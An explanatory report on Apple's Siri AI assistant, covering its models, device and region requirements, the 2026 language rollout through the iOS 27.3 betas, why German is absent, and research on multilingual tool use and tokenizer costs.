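# Siri AI's language rollout after iOS 27.2 and the absence of German

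## What Siri AI is and what a user needs to run it

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. Apple announced it at its developers' conference on 8 June 2026, released it in English on 14 September, and added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October with the 27.2 system updates. In the October notice, quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026), Apple promised to add Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Traditional Chinese by the end of the year. German is on neither list, and Apple has given no date for it, as *Siri AI* (Nicolas, 2026) noted on the German news site ifun.de on 27 October.

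Users in Germany also cannot run Siri AI in any language on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, because Apple withholds it from those devices throughout the European Union. It does run there on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset. Apple attributes the restriction to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms, including a duty to let other companies' products use the same system features as the platform owner's products. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that regulators' reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps.

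### What it does that the older Siri did not

The older Siri works best with short, self-contained commands, such as setting an alarm, calling a contact or reading out the weather. It has little information beyond the words of the command. Most of what is new in Siri AI comes from giving the assistant more information.

Some of that material is the user's own. In the press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) gave the examples of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple calls this "personal context understanding". It covers messages, mail and photos, as well as other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, the search function built into Apple's systems.

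The assistant can also use whatever is on the screen. Someone who receives a text about a shared dinner can ask Siri what to bring, then have it add a recipe to the Notes app, without explaining which dinner they mean. When the answer is neither on the screen nor in the user's own data, such as the date of the next solar eclipse, Siri AI searches the web and writes a reply. The user can ask follow-up questions, and a new Siri app saves the conversations and syncs them across devices.

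Actions inside apps are less new. People could already send a WhatsApp message or start an Audible book through Siri, and Apple speaks only of "even more" such actions. The additions include drafting an email from scratch and editing a set of photos before sharing them. In September, Apple still described several actions in other companies' apps as coming soon, including drafting mail in Microsoft Outlook.

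In its notice on the September system releases, Apple (2026) described two further functions that grew out of these. A Siri mode in the iPhone's camera can split a restaurant bill from a photo, and Write with Siri drafts and revises text wherever the user types. In Mail and Messages, Write with Siri can imitate the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with a given recipient.

### One request, from speech to result

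MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reprints Apple's September announcement, which contains a good test case. A user asks Siri what a relative who is coming to visit suggested they do together. Siri searches the messages and finds that the relative wants to bake a family recipe. It then pulls up the cooking instructions from an email the relative sent earlier and adds the ingredients to the grocery list in Reminders. Apple has not published a trace of such a request, but its technical and privacy pages describe most of the steps.

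To make a request, the user says "Hey Siri" or presses the side button and speaks. Depending on the device and its settings, the device processes the speech itself or sends the audio to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the Siri settings show where the speech is processed.

In a privacy notice written before Siri AI came out, Apple explained that a model on the device then checks whether the device can complete the task alone. If it cannot, the device sends only the data relevant to the request to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for AI work. The rebuilt Siri seems to follow the same principle. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, on the aim of matching each request to whichever model gives the best response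 with the least delay.

A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator searches messages and mail on the device, using the Spotlight index, a catalogue of the content stored there. It finds first the message about baking and then the email with the recipe. Because the index works entirely on the device, the phone does not need to send the whole mailbox to a server. If a server has to help, the phone should send only the few passages relevant to the question.

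A model must then work out that the suggested activity is baking, that baking needs the recipe, and that the recipe's ingredients belong on the grocery list. Apple does not disclose which model handles which request, but it assigns "agentic tool use", in which a model operates other software over several steps, to its largest server model. The recipe request fits that description, so it may well go to a server, but this is an inference.

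The last step takes place back on the device. The orchestrator writes the ingredients into Reminders using what Apple calls the App Toolbox, apparently the set of actions that installed apps offer, and Siri reports the result. If the user had asked for a recipe from the web instead, all or part of the request might have gone to Apple for a web search, as Apple explains in its notice on Siri and search.

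### The models and Google's part in them

Behind these steps stands a family of five models. Apple described them on its machine-learning site when it announced Siri AI. (Parameters, in the table, are the numerical values that a model acquires in training; their count is a rough measure of its size.)

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
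| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time; more expressive voices and better dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | The general server model, built for speed and efficiency |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Creates and edits images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and agentic tool use |

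At 20 billion parameters, AFM 3 Core Advanced is unusually large for a phone. A model normally has to fit entirely in working memory, and a phone has too little for a model this size. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, which has more space but is slower. For each prompt, the system loads a core that is always active and the parts that suit the request. It changes the selection only occasionally while generating the answer, because swapping parts for every word would take too long. This method needs recent hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro or a Mac with an M3 chip and 12 gigabytes of memory. Older compatible devices run Siri AI without the new voices and the improved dictation.

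Apple has been more open about Google's role in hosting the models than about its role in training them. In its June release on the wider set of AI features, Apple (2026) called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models", which doesn't specify how Gemini was used. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that Apple trained its own cloud models and then refined them with data from Google's most advanced models, rather than rebranding Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually larger one. The two accounts are compatible, but Apple's technical description confirms neither in detail. Subramanya said the largest model was on par with Google's best in quality.

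Until this year, Private Cloud Compute ran only in Apple's own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced its first extension to another company's data centres, those of Google Cloud. The hardest requests are therefore processed outside Apple's buildings. Apple promises that its servers, at Google as in its own data centres, do not store personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and says that outside experts can verify this.

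### The conditions for use

MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI now speaks French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2026) reprints the terms that Apple attached to the October update. Apple fills in the devices and settings on its support page. Taken together, a user needs:

- a device that can run Apple Intelligence, Apple's wider set of AI features: an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 on, an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later, a few other recent iPads and Macs, a Vision Pro, or a recent Apple Watch paired with a suitable iPhone;
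- a version 27 system, and for any language other than English the 27.2 update;
- the device language and the Siri language both set to the same supported language, which at present means English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese or Spanish;
- a region in which Apple offers Siri AI on that device;
- an age of at least 13.

The hardware requirements are fairly low. Nicolas notes that even Macs with the M1 chip, which Apple introduced in 2020, can run Siri AI. The models take up to 8 gigabytes of storage on most devices and up to 14 on those that hold the larger model. Languages must also be downloaded, and a user who changes Siri's language may lose the AI features until the download finishes.

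Region is the condition that varies most between devices. Mainland China is restricted as well as the EU. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), neither Siri AI nor the other new AI features will be available there while the company works through regulatory requirements.

A user must meet all of the conditions at once, and meeting only four is not enough. For example, an adult in Munich might have an iPhone 17 and a five-year-old MacBook, both fully updated. Siri AI works on their Mac when the system language and Siri are set to English or French, but not when they are set back to German. It is unavailable on their iPhone whatever language they choose.

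Even users who meet every requirement get a product that Apple labels a beta. The label applies only to Siri AI, which Apple does not yet present as finished. The version 27 systems that include it are finished public releases, unlike the developer betas that Apple gives app makers beforehand. MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) reported in June that even the launch version would count as a beta, two years after Apple had first previewed a more personal Siri. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) confirmed this shortly before the release. Siri AI also has daily usage limits because it relies partly on servers, and Apple plans to sell expanded access later.

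### Siri AI and Apple Intelligence

Much confusion about German support comes from the names Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. Apple Intelligence is the umbrella term for AI features across Apple's apps, such as notification summaries, photo editing, image generation and live translation. Siri AI uses the same models but is a separate product with its own list of languages. Apple Intelligence supports sixteen languages, including German, while Siri AI supports only six of them. Four of the remaining ten are due by the end of the year. The other six are German, Danish, Dutch, Italian, Swedish and Simplified Chinese.

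A German speaker with a compatible iPhone can therefore already use a good part of Apple's AI. The phone can summarise voicemail in German and translate German messages, and the new photo tools work in the EU. Some other Apple Intelligence features, such as suggestions in Mail, are available only in English.

The underlying models can evidently handle German. Apple had human graders compare AFM 3 Cloud with its 2025 predecessor on general text tasks. They preferred the new model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the old one on 8.7 percent, and Apple reports consistent gains across four groups of languages. German is grouped with Portuguese, French, Italian, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, five of which now have Siri AI. However, Apple published no separate figure for German, and the graders judged written answers, not tasks such as finding the right email and then changing the right list.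 Apple has released no results by language for those tasks.

According to its support page, Apple still offers Writing Tools, the earlier set of functions for proofreading and rewriting text, to "users without Siri AI writing support". These users include anyone whose device is set to German.

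## How the languages were released, from English to the year-end four

Apple adds languages to Siri AI in batches, each with an update to its operating systems. The four languages due by the end of 2026 are in 27.3, which had reached its last stage of testing by 8 December but was not yet out.

| Date in 2026 | What Apple did | Siri AI languages in public release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Announced Siri AI and opened it to developers for testing | None |
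| 9 September | Set 14 September for English and October for five more languages | None |
| 14 September | Released version 27 with Siri AI in English | 1 |
| 16 September | Gave developers the first 27.2 beta, with new languages | 1 |
| 26 October | Released 27.2 with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish; promised four more languages by the end of the year | 6 |
| 3 November | Gave developers the first 27.3 beta | 6 |
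| 16 November | Second 27.3 beta | 6 |
| 30 November | Third 27.3 beta, open to public testers a day later | 6 |
| 7 December | 27.3 release candidate | 6 |

### English in September, five languages in October

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June and let developers start testing it that day, but gave no exact date for the public release. At the iPhone event on 9 September, Apple's vice president of AI product marketing, Lilian Rincon, said English would arrive with iOS 27 on 14 September and the next five languages in October, as 9to5Mac reported. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* described the same plan and noted that people running the test versions of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 already had the assistant in English.

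Apple kept to the first date, releasing iOS 27 on Monday 14 September, as AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported. Two days later, Apple gave developers the first beta of 27.2. *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that the beta extended Siri AI to several more languages. Two days is too short to prepare a language, so Apple must have been working on the second batch while it was still finishing the English release. The gaps between public releases are therefore a poor guide to how long Apple needs to develop a language.

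The five languages reached everyone on 26 October, five days before the end of the month Apple had named. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026), their speakers could use the assistant straight away to find personal information and carry out tasks with several steps.

### Apple's promise of 26 October

Apple announced the second batch in a short newsroom notice titled "Siri AI is available in more languages starting today". In the passages Tsai quotes, Apple said the five languages were available immediately and that Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese were "coming by the end of the year".

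The second phrase sets a deadline of 31 December but no release date. The sentence doesn't mention 27.3, and the link between that update and the four languages comes from later betas. Apple opened the sentence by saying that language support "will continue to expand", but gave a deadline only for the four languages it named. German, Italian and Dutch speakers can infer that Apple intends to add more languages at some point, but not when theirs will arrive. Simplified Chinese has no date either. It is the written form used in mainland China, where Apple still lacks regulatory clearance for Siri AI.

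Apple did not choose the four in the order in which it added languages to Apple Intelligence. MacRumors' *iOS 26.1 Adds New Apple Intelligence Languages and Expands AirPods Live Translation* (2025) reported in September 2025 that Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Traditional Chinese were joining the wider set of AI features, together with Danish, Dutch, Swedish and European Portuguese. Apple Intelligence already supported German. The first four are now ahead of German in the Siri AI rollout, while Danish, Dutch and Swedish, like German, are still not included.

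Apple's record on promises like this is mixed. This autumn it met both of the targets it set on 9 September, but it took two years to deliver the more personal Siri it previewed in 2024. The promise of 26 October is more like the September targets, because it concerns more languages for a product that already exists. Apple also backed it up quickly with software that people could test.

### The four languages in the 27.3 betas

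The first developer beta of 27.3 came out on 3 November. Hardy's *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026) focused on another change, which lets developers begin connecting their own apps to the assistant. The Chinese-language press gave the languages more attention. Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3扩展Siri AI* (2026), which draws on MacRumors, put Traditional Chinese in its headline. It is dated 4 November because of the time difference.

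DoNews' *iOS 27.3 Beta上线* (2026) reported four new languages in the beta, including Traditional Chinese, for a total of ten. A language model wrote the item, according to the site's disclaimer, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But the total matches Apple's promise to add four languages to the existing six.

Later reports name all four languages. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) lists Traditional Chinese, Vietnamese, Turkish and Norwegian among the features already in the betas. It describes the third beta, released on 30 November, as mostly bug fixes and polish, and says most of the larger additions arrived in the first two. Levytam's *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (2026) reports that Apple released the same builds to public testers a day later. Vietnamese speakers with a suitable device, in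 a region where Apple offers Siri AI, can therefore try Siri AI in their language before the release without being developers, but they have to accept unfinished software and should back up the device first.

On 7 December, Apple issued the release candidate, the final test build before the public release. Caruana (2026), in *Apple seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 release candidates*, expects Apple to ship this build unless testing turns up a problem. MacDailyNews' *Apple seeds iOS 27.3 and macOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026) again names the four languages, for the Mac as well as the iPhone and iPad, but lists them under "expected" features.

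That caution has some basis. Apple tested a redesigned Health app in the 27.2 betas but pulled it before the public release, and the app is only now returning with 27.3. Apple now seems unlikely to pull the four languages. They have stayed on the feature lists through to the release candidate, and Apple has publicly committed to them and has little time left to deliver them in any other update this year.

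Speakers of the new languages should start with a more capable assistant than English speakers had in September, because the 27.3 update adds actions in about fifteen of Apple's own apps. Siri AI will be able to unsubscribe the user from mailing lists, schedule messages, tidy up files and answer questions about a whole web page instead of only the part on the screen. Neither Caruana nor MacDailyNews lists these actions by language, so some may come to the new languages later.

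The same update introduces the daily usage limits that Apple announced earlier. According to Caruana, they apply to the heavier features that run on Apple's servers, and an iCloud+ storage plan of 200 gigabytes or more raises them. English speakers had Siri AI for about three months before the limits began, while speakers of Norwegian or Turkish will have the limits from the first day.

### From announcement to release, in days

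So far, Apple has introduced new languages in three public stages. It announces a language, adds it to a developer beta, and then releases it to everyone in the finished update. The table shows how long the first two batches took and which stage the third had reached by 8 December.

| Batch | Announcement to first developer beta | First developer beta to public release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
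| English, version 27 | 0 days | 98 days | 98 days |
| Five languages, 27.2 | 7 days | 40 days | 47 days |
| Four languages, 27.3 | 8 days | 35 days so far | 43 days so far |

The English release is a poor guide to the others because Apple was testing a new assistant along with a year's worth of system changes, which it does over a whole summer. The October batch is a better match for the December one, since both add a handful of languages to a working product in a smaller update. The two have also begun almost identically, with seven and eight days between announcement and beta.

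If the four languages take the same 40 days from first beta to release, they will come out on Sunday 13 December. Counting 47 days from the announcement gives Saturday 12 December. Apple released both version 27 and 27.2 on a Monday, so Monday 14 December is the natural guess.

One comparable batch is a weak basis for a forecast, but other estimates are similar. MacDailyNews expects the release between 14 and 16 December, if the builds prove stable. Caruana thinks it will come about a week after the release candidate, and Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 27.3 und Co* on the German site Apfelpage, wrote that the final version was expected in the middle of the month. These estimates all rest on Apple's past habits, so they are not fully independent. Apple has indicated only that 27.3 will come in December.

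A problem unrelated to languages could still delay Vietnamese and Turkish, because they share an update with everything else in 27.3. In the second beta, for example, Siri AI could show content that apps had marked as available only after the user unlocks the device, without first asking for a face scan, fingerprint or passcode. Apple fixed this in the third beta, but if the fix had taken longer, the two languages might have had to wait for it. Apple does have some time to fix a problem found late, since a release on 14 December would leave 17 days before the deadline, enough for the second release candidate that MacDailyNews considers possible.

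### Regional variants

In its October notice, Apple lists French, Portuguese and Spanish without saying which countries' versions it means, although a voice assistant has to handle local accents, vocabulary and place names. Chinese is the only language Apple qualifies, but "Traditional" describes a form of writing, so it is unclear whether Siri AI will understand the Mandarin spoken in Taiwan, the Cantonese spoken in Hong Kong, or both.

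Apple has been more exact about Apple Intelligence. The list that MacRumors published in 2025 has separate entries for English in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, South Africa and India. It also includes Portuguese (Portugal) as a separate addition. That list cannot be assumed to apply to Siri AI, which supports fewer languages and may support fewer variants.

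Caruana, who writes for Australian readers, says that Siri AI's English support covers them. Support for related features has been less even. Apple extended the redesigned Health app, which uses Apple Intelligence for personal guidance, to what it calls "global English" in a separate step in November.

Portuguese is the least certain case. When Apple Intelligence gained European Portuguese in 2025, the older Siri still supported only Brazilian Portuguese, according to BGR's *iOS 26.1 To Expand Apple Intelligence And AirPods Live Translation*. Siri AI may support both varieties or still only the Brazilian one, and "Portuguese" could mean either. In Portugal, the difference matters mainly to people with a Mac or a Vision Pro, since the EU block keeps Siri AI off iPhones there.

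*Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages* (Blake, 2026) presented the October release to Canadian readers as the addition of French. This suggests that French speakers in Canada can use Siri AI, but not that Apple has tuned it to Quebec French.

Not every device that runs Siri AI supports all ten languages. Siri AI first comes to the HomePod mini 2, Apple's small loudspeaker, with 27.3, but only for users who also have an iPhone or iPad that can run Apple Intelligence. According to Schwarzenbach, it will start on the speaker in English only, and only in certain countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

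### The mistaken report of German in 27.3

iTouch.hu's *Új nyelvekkel bővült a Siri AI az iOS 27.3-ban* (2026), published in Hungarian on the day of the first 27.3 beta, gives the correct number of new languages, four, but wrongly names them as German, Italian, Dutch and Russian.

Apple had named a different set of four languages eight days earlier, and MacDailyNews found those four in the betas. Sina's report on the first beta also includes Traditional Chinese, which is missing from the Hungarian list. Russian is especially unlikely because it is not among the sixteen languages of Apple Intelligence, and every other Siri AI language was supported there first.

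The Hungarian article contains a second error, which suggests careless writing. It says that Siri AI previously worked only in English, although Apple had released five other languages the week before. English plus the four new languages would make five, but the article gives a total of ten.

iTouch.hu credits a 9to5Mac article of 3 November. The web address of that article refers to "these new languages" without naming any, much like the headline that Christoffel used for the first 27.2 beta. Someone working from the headline alone would have had to guess the names, and German, Italian and Dutch would have been reasonable guesses for a European reader. That is only one possible explanation, and the mistake may have arisen in some other way.

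German would first have to appear in a later beta. Even if Apple had started testing it on 8 December and it took 40 days, as the October languages did, its public release would fall on 17 January 2027.

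## What it takes to add a language to an assistant

Apple has not explained why Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Traditional Chinese come before German. One natural guess is that German is harder to add, because a new language takes much more than translated menus. The assistant has to turn speech into text, work out what the user wants, choose the right action in the right app, find names and dates in the user's messages, and answer in a natural voice. Each step depends on the one before it, so one weak step can make the whole request fail. Apple then has to test all of this for quality and safety.

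### One request in three languages

Suppose a user says, "Show me the message I got from Anna yesterday."

| Language | The request | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Dün Anna'dan aldığım mesajı göster | Yesterday Anna-from that-I-received message show |
| Vietnamese | Cho tôi xem tin nhắn tôi nhận được từ Anna hôm qua | Let me see message I received from Anna yesterday |
| Norwegian, Bokmål | Vis meg meldingen jeg fikk fra Anna i går | Show me the-message I got from Anna yesterday |
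| Norwegian, Nynorsk | Vis meg meldinga eg fekk frå Anna i går | The same |

Turkish uses endings where English uses separate words. The ending *-dan* on Anna means "from", and *aldığım* packs "that I received" into one word. The endings also change with the sounds before them, so "from" is *-dan* after Anna, *-den* after Emre and *-tan* after Murat. The assistant has to strip the ending off the name before it can look up the contact. An apostrophe separates the two in writing, but it isn't pronounced.

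Vietnamese has no such endings, but it uses tone to tell words apart. *Nhắn*, "to message", differs only in tone from *nhăn*, "to wrinkle", and *nhẵn*, "smooth". Northern speakers use six tones, while most southern speakers merge two of them, so the same word can sound different in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City.

Norwegian is the closest of the three to English in word order, but it has two official written standards, which differ in four of the nine words here. Most Norwegians also speak a local dialect, in which "I" may sound like *jei*, *eg*, *æ* or *i*. In its October notice, Apple promises only "Norwegian", without naming a standard or any dialects.

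### From the user's voice to Siri's

**Speech recognition** turns a recording into text. It tends to fail on names and on accents that were rare in its training data. If it transcribes "Anna" as "Hanna", every later step will use the wrong name. In Norwegian, it also has to write a speaker's *æ* as either *jeg* or *eg*. In Apple's dictation tests, evaluators preferred its new on-device model to the old system by 44.7 to 17.6 percent, but the company's June 2026 post does not break that result down by language.

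**The language model** takes the text and any messages the device has found, and produces a reply or a plan of action. It can misread the grammar. In Turkish, for example, changing one letter turns *aldığım* ("that I received") into *aldığın* ("that you received"). The model can also interpret the request correctly but reply in English.

**Action matching** turns the plan into a command that an app can carry out. It takes the plan and a list of available actions, and fills in fields such as the action (search messages), the sender (Anna) and the date (yesterday's). If the model puts "Anna'dan" in the sender field instead of "Anna", the app may find no such contact. The model may also chat about the message instead of searching for it.

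**Reading personal data** means comparing those fields with what is stored on the device and returning the right items. Vietnamese speakers often type without accents, so *nhan* in an old message could stand for *nhắn*, *nhận* or several other words. Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i, and software that follows English rules for capitals will confuse them. *Halv sju* in Norwegian and *halb sieben* in German both mean 6:30, but "half seven" in British English means 7:30. An assistant that reads the Norwegian or German phrase the British way will set a reminder an hour late without any warning.

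**The spoken voice** turns a written reply into sound. Typical faults are wrong stress, foreign names read by local rules and, in Vietnamese, a wrong tone that produces a different word. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of Apple's built-in AI models, indicates the scale of the work. It found 320 model files on a test device with iOS 26.1. The largest named family was voice services, with 32 models for four locales (regional versions of a language). Siri AI's new expressive voices come from a single larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. Listeners rated it 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the older system, but the published ratings are not broken down by language. Using a single model may reduce the number Apple has to build, but Apple still needs native listeners to judge each language.

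**Testing** uses a large set of sample requests to grade the assistant and list its faults. It fails when the samples do not resemble what people say, or when the graders miss an insult that any local would recognise.

### How Apple trains and tests its models in other languages

The most detailed account of adding languages is Apple's (2025) technical report on the previous generation of its models, which were designed for 16 languages. Apple enlarged the vocabulary, the set of text pieces a model reads and writes, from 100,000 to 150,000 entries to make room for the newer languages.

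Late in the main training, Apple raised the share of multilingual data from 8 to 30 percent. Apple found that this helped the other languages as much as using 30 percent from the start, with less risk of making the models worse at English. It also adjusted the mix so that the models would see enough text in the smaller languages without memorising it. In the next stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions, English examples outnumbered those in all other languages combined by four to one. After a final round of training on human preferences, graders in multilingual comparisons preferred the results to those of the earlier stage by 16 to 9.

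Apple added the languages in batches to keep quality high and avoid making the existing languages worse. These goals explain why it used batches, but not how it chose the languages for each one.

The finished models were still weaker outside English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, Apple's server model scored 80.2 percent in English and 74.6 percent on the multilingual version. The on-device model dropped from 67.9 to 60.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped much less, from 85.7 to 84.0 percent. The multilingual scores are averages over several languages, and the test measures only knowledge, which is part of what an assistant needs.

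Apple collected hundreds of prompts in each language from native speakers for its quality tests, because its raters found translated prompts unnatural. Graders also checked whether answers sounded right for the region, such as using "football" rather than "soccer" for a British user. To intercept harmful prompts, Apple trained guardrail models on data in each language. It had native speakers refine the safety test sets and asked people in each locale to try to provoke bad output. If a slur still gets through, Apple can add it to a list of terms that trigger a warning or block the result.

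The part of the report closest to Siri AI concerns tool use. Apple built a practice environment with working tools and realistic databases. A human annotator made a request, watched the model call a series of tools, corrected the first wrong step and let the model continue from there. Apple trained on the corrected sequences but does not say which languages they were in. Repeating this work for Turkish or German would take fluent annotators and databases with local names, dates and addresses. It may well be the most expensive part of adding a language, though Apple has published no costs.

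Apple's June 2026 post gives test results for its models in 25 languages, counting Chinese once, while Siri AI works in six. The results put German in a group with French, Japanese and Korean, and Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese in another with Danish, Dutch and Swedish. A further group adds ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Polish. The lack of a language model that can write decent text is therefore probably not what keeps most languages out of Siri AI.

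Apple assigns tool use to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but the post gives no tool-use score for this model and no results by language group. The post does report gains over the standard server model in overall satisfaction, of about 10 percent for text answers and 14 percent for answers about images, and a 14 percent gain in mathematics.

### How well models choose actions outside English

Independent studies fill part of this gap. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) found that even strong multilingual models working in Bulgarian had trouble deciding when to use a tool and writing the command in the right format, and tended to mix up languages. Further training on 10,035 Bulgarian and English examples improved accuracy by up to 28.75 percent. The models had between 2.6 and 27 billion parameters, so the smallest was about the size of Apple's basic on-device model.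 If Apple's models have similar weaknesses, a fairly small set of good examples could fix many of them.

It also matters which part of the exchange is in the new language. When a user speaks Turkish, the descriptions the model uses to choose between app actions could be in Turkish or English. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) varied the language of the request and the descriptions separately for this reason. Apple could in principle avoid part of the problem by keeping all its descriptions in English.

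*SEATauBench* (2026) tested models with tool descriptions in several languages. The models completed 68 percent of tasks at the first attempt when all the descriptions were in English, and 55 percent when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. Most of the drop came with Thai, the first language added, and adding the others lowered the rate comparatively little. The experiment changed the tools' language rather than the user's, so it doesn't show how well a model follows a request in Vietnamese.

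*The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a tool-calling test translated into Traditional Chinese. Models much smaller than the largest server systems can therefore call tools in Traditional Chinese if their developers train them for it.

These results don't carry over directly to Turkish, Norwegian or German. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) criticises earlier multilingual tests of tool calling as limited in scope and experimental control, and notes that one of them was a translated English dataset. Apple's raters had the same complaint about translated prompts. A model might pass such a test and still mishandle requests as people in Ankara or Bergen phrase them.

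### Tokens, and how many each language needs

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters, joins the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. English dominates most such bodies of text, so common English words end up as single tokens, while words in other languages more often stay in pieces.

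So the same message can take more tokens in one language than in another. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found differences of up to 15 times in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. Researchers call the ratio of a language's token count to that of English the token premium. In a language with a premium of 1.5, a text that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes 1,500. The model needs more computation to read it and has less room left for the user's other messages.

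The best comparisons use professional translations of the same sentences. The figures below come from *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026), except those for Traditional Chinese and Vietnamese, which come from *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026). The studies used different texts, but the figure for Simplified Chinese on OpenAI's tokenizer was 1.26 in both.

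| Language | OpenAI tokenizer (GPT-4o) | Google tokenizer (Gemma 3) | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | Since September |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | Since October |
| Simplified Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | No date |
| German | 1.30 | 1.31 | No date |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | Since October |
| Italian | 1.40 | 1.29 | No date |
| Traditional Chinese | 1.42 | – | Due by the end of 2026 |
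| Vietnamese | 1.50 | – | Due by the end of 2026 |

German needs fewer tokens than French on both tokenizers, and also on the other four for which Serval measured both languages.

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) gives a far higher premium for Vietnamese, 3.56, on the same OpenAI tokenizer. The difference probably comes from how the test text stores its accents. A computer can store *ắ* as one character or as a plain *a* followed by two separate marks, and the separate marks use extra tokens. Câmara found a premium of only 1.47 with the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, which joins such marks to their letters first. Apple can avoid the problem with the same simple step.

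Turkish figures are less directly comparable because they count tokens per word or per character. *TokSuite* (2025) found between 1.69 and 6.49 tokens per Turkish word, depending on which of 14 tokenizers was used. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, compared 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles, and all of them needed more tokens per character for Turkish than for German. Google's Gemma 2 needed 2.3 times as many tokens per character for Turkish as for English, and 1.4 times as many for German.

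Norwegian seems to need few tokens per word. Churchill and Skiena describe it as efficiently encoded, along with Danish and Swedish, but give no number. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured 1.87 tokens per word for Danish and 1.91 for Swedish, compared with 1.23 for English, 1.52 for French and 1.76 for German. Written Norwegian Bokmål is very similar to Danish, so its figure is probably close.

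By this measure, German appears to need more tokens than French, the reverse of the table above, mainly because German writes compounds as single words. For example, "birthday invitation" is one word in German, *Geburtstagseinladung*, so the tokens in a German message are divided among fewer words. For an assistant, the number of tokens in the whole message matters more than the number per word.

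German has one weakness in tokenization. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) measured the share of boundaries between meaningful parts of words that a tokenizer finds. Gemma 3's tokenizer found 51 percent in Turkish, 30 percent in Norwegian and 23 percent in German. But a tokenizer that splits words into more pieces will find more boundaries by chance, which probably inflates the Turkish score.

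Extra tokens make a model slower and may also make it less capable. Chiu found that models tend to do better in languages where the tokenizer keeps more words whole. This is only a correlation, since a language that the tokenizer's vocabulary covers well usually has plenty of training text too.

A premium is also partly the developer's choice. In an experiment with small tokenizers, Serval raised the share of French in the training text from zero to a quarter, and the French premium fell from about 1.8 to 1.17. But favouring one language can hurt another. A tokenizer that Serval designed for French needed 38 percent more tokens for German than a comparable one from the French company Mistral. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a tokenizer built to give 17 European languages, including German, roughly equal token counts.

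No such measurements are public for Apple's own tokenizer, which leaves some doubt about how efficiently it handles German. Gubler (2026) found in *Tokka-Bench* that the way a vocabulary is divided among languages matters more than its size, so we can infer little about German from the 150,000 entries in Apple's. A tokenizer can handle German badly even when it does better with a smaller language. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 uses 92 percent more tokens for German than the median model does, but only 11 percent more for Bulgarian.

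### Could difficulty explain Apple's order?

Apple has documented that it adds languages in phases to protect quality. It has not published how it chooses the order, so any explanation of the order is an inference.

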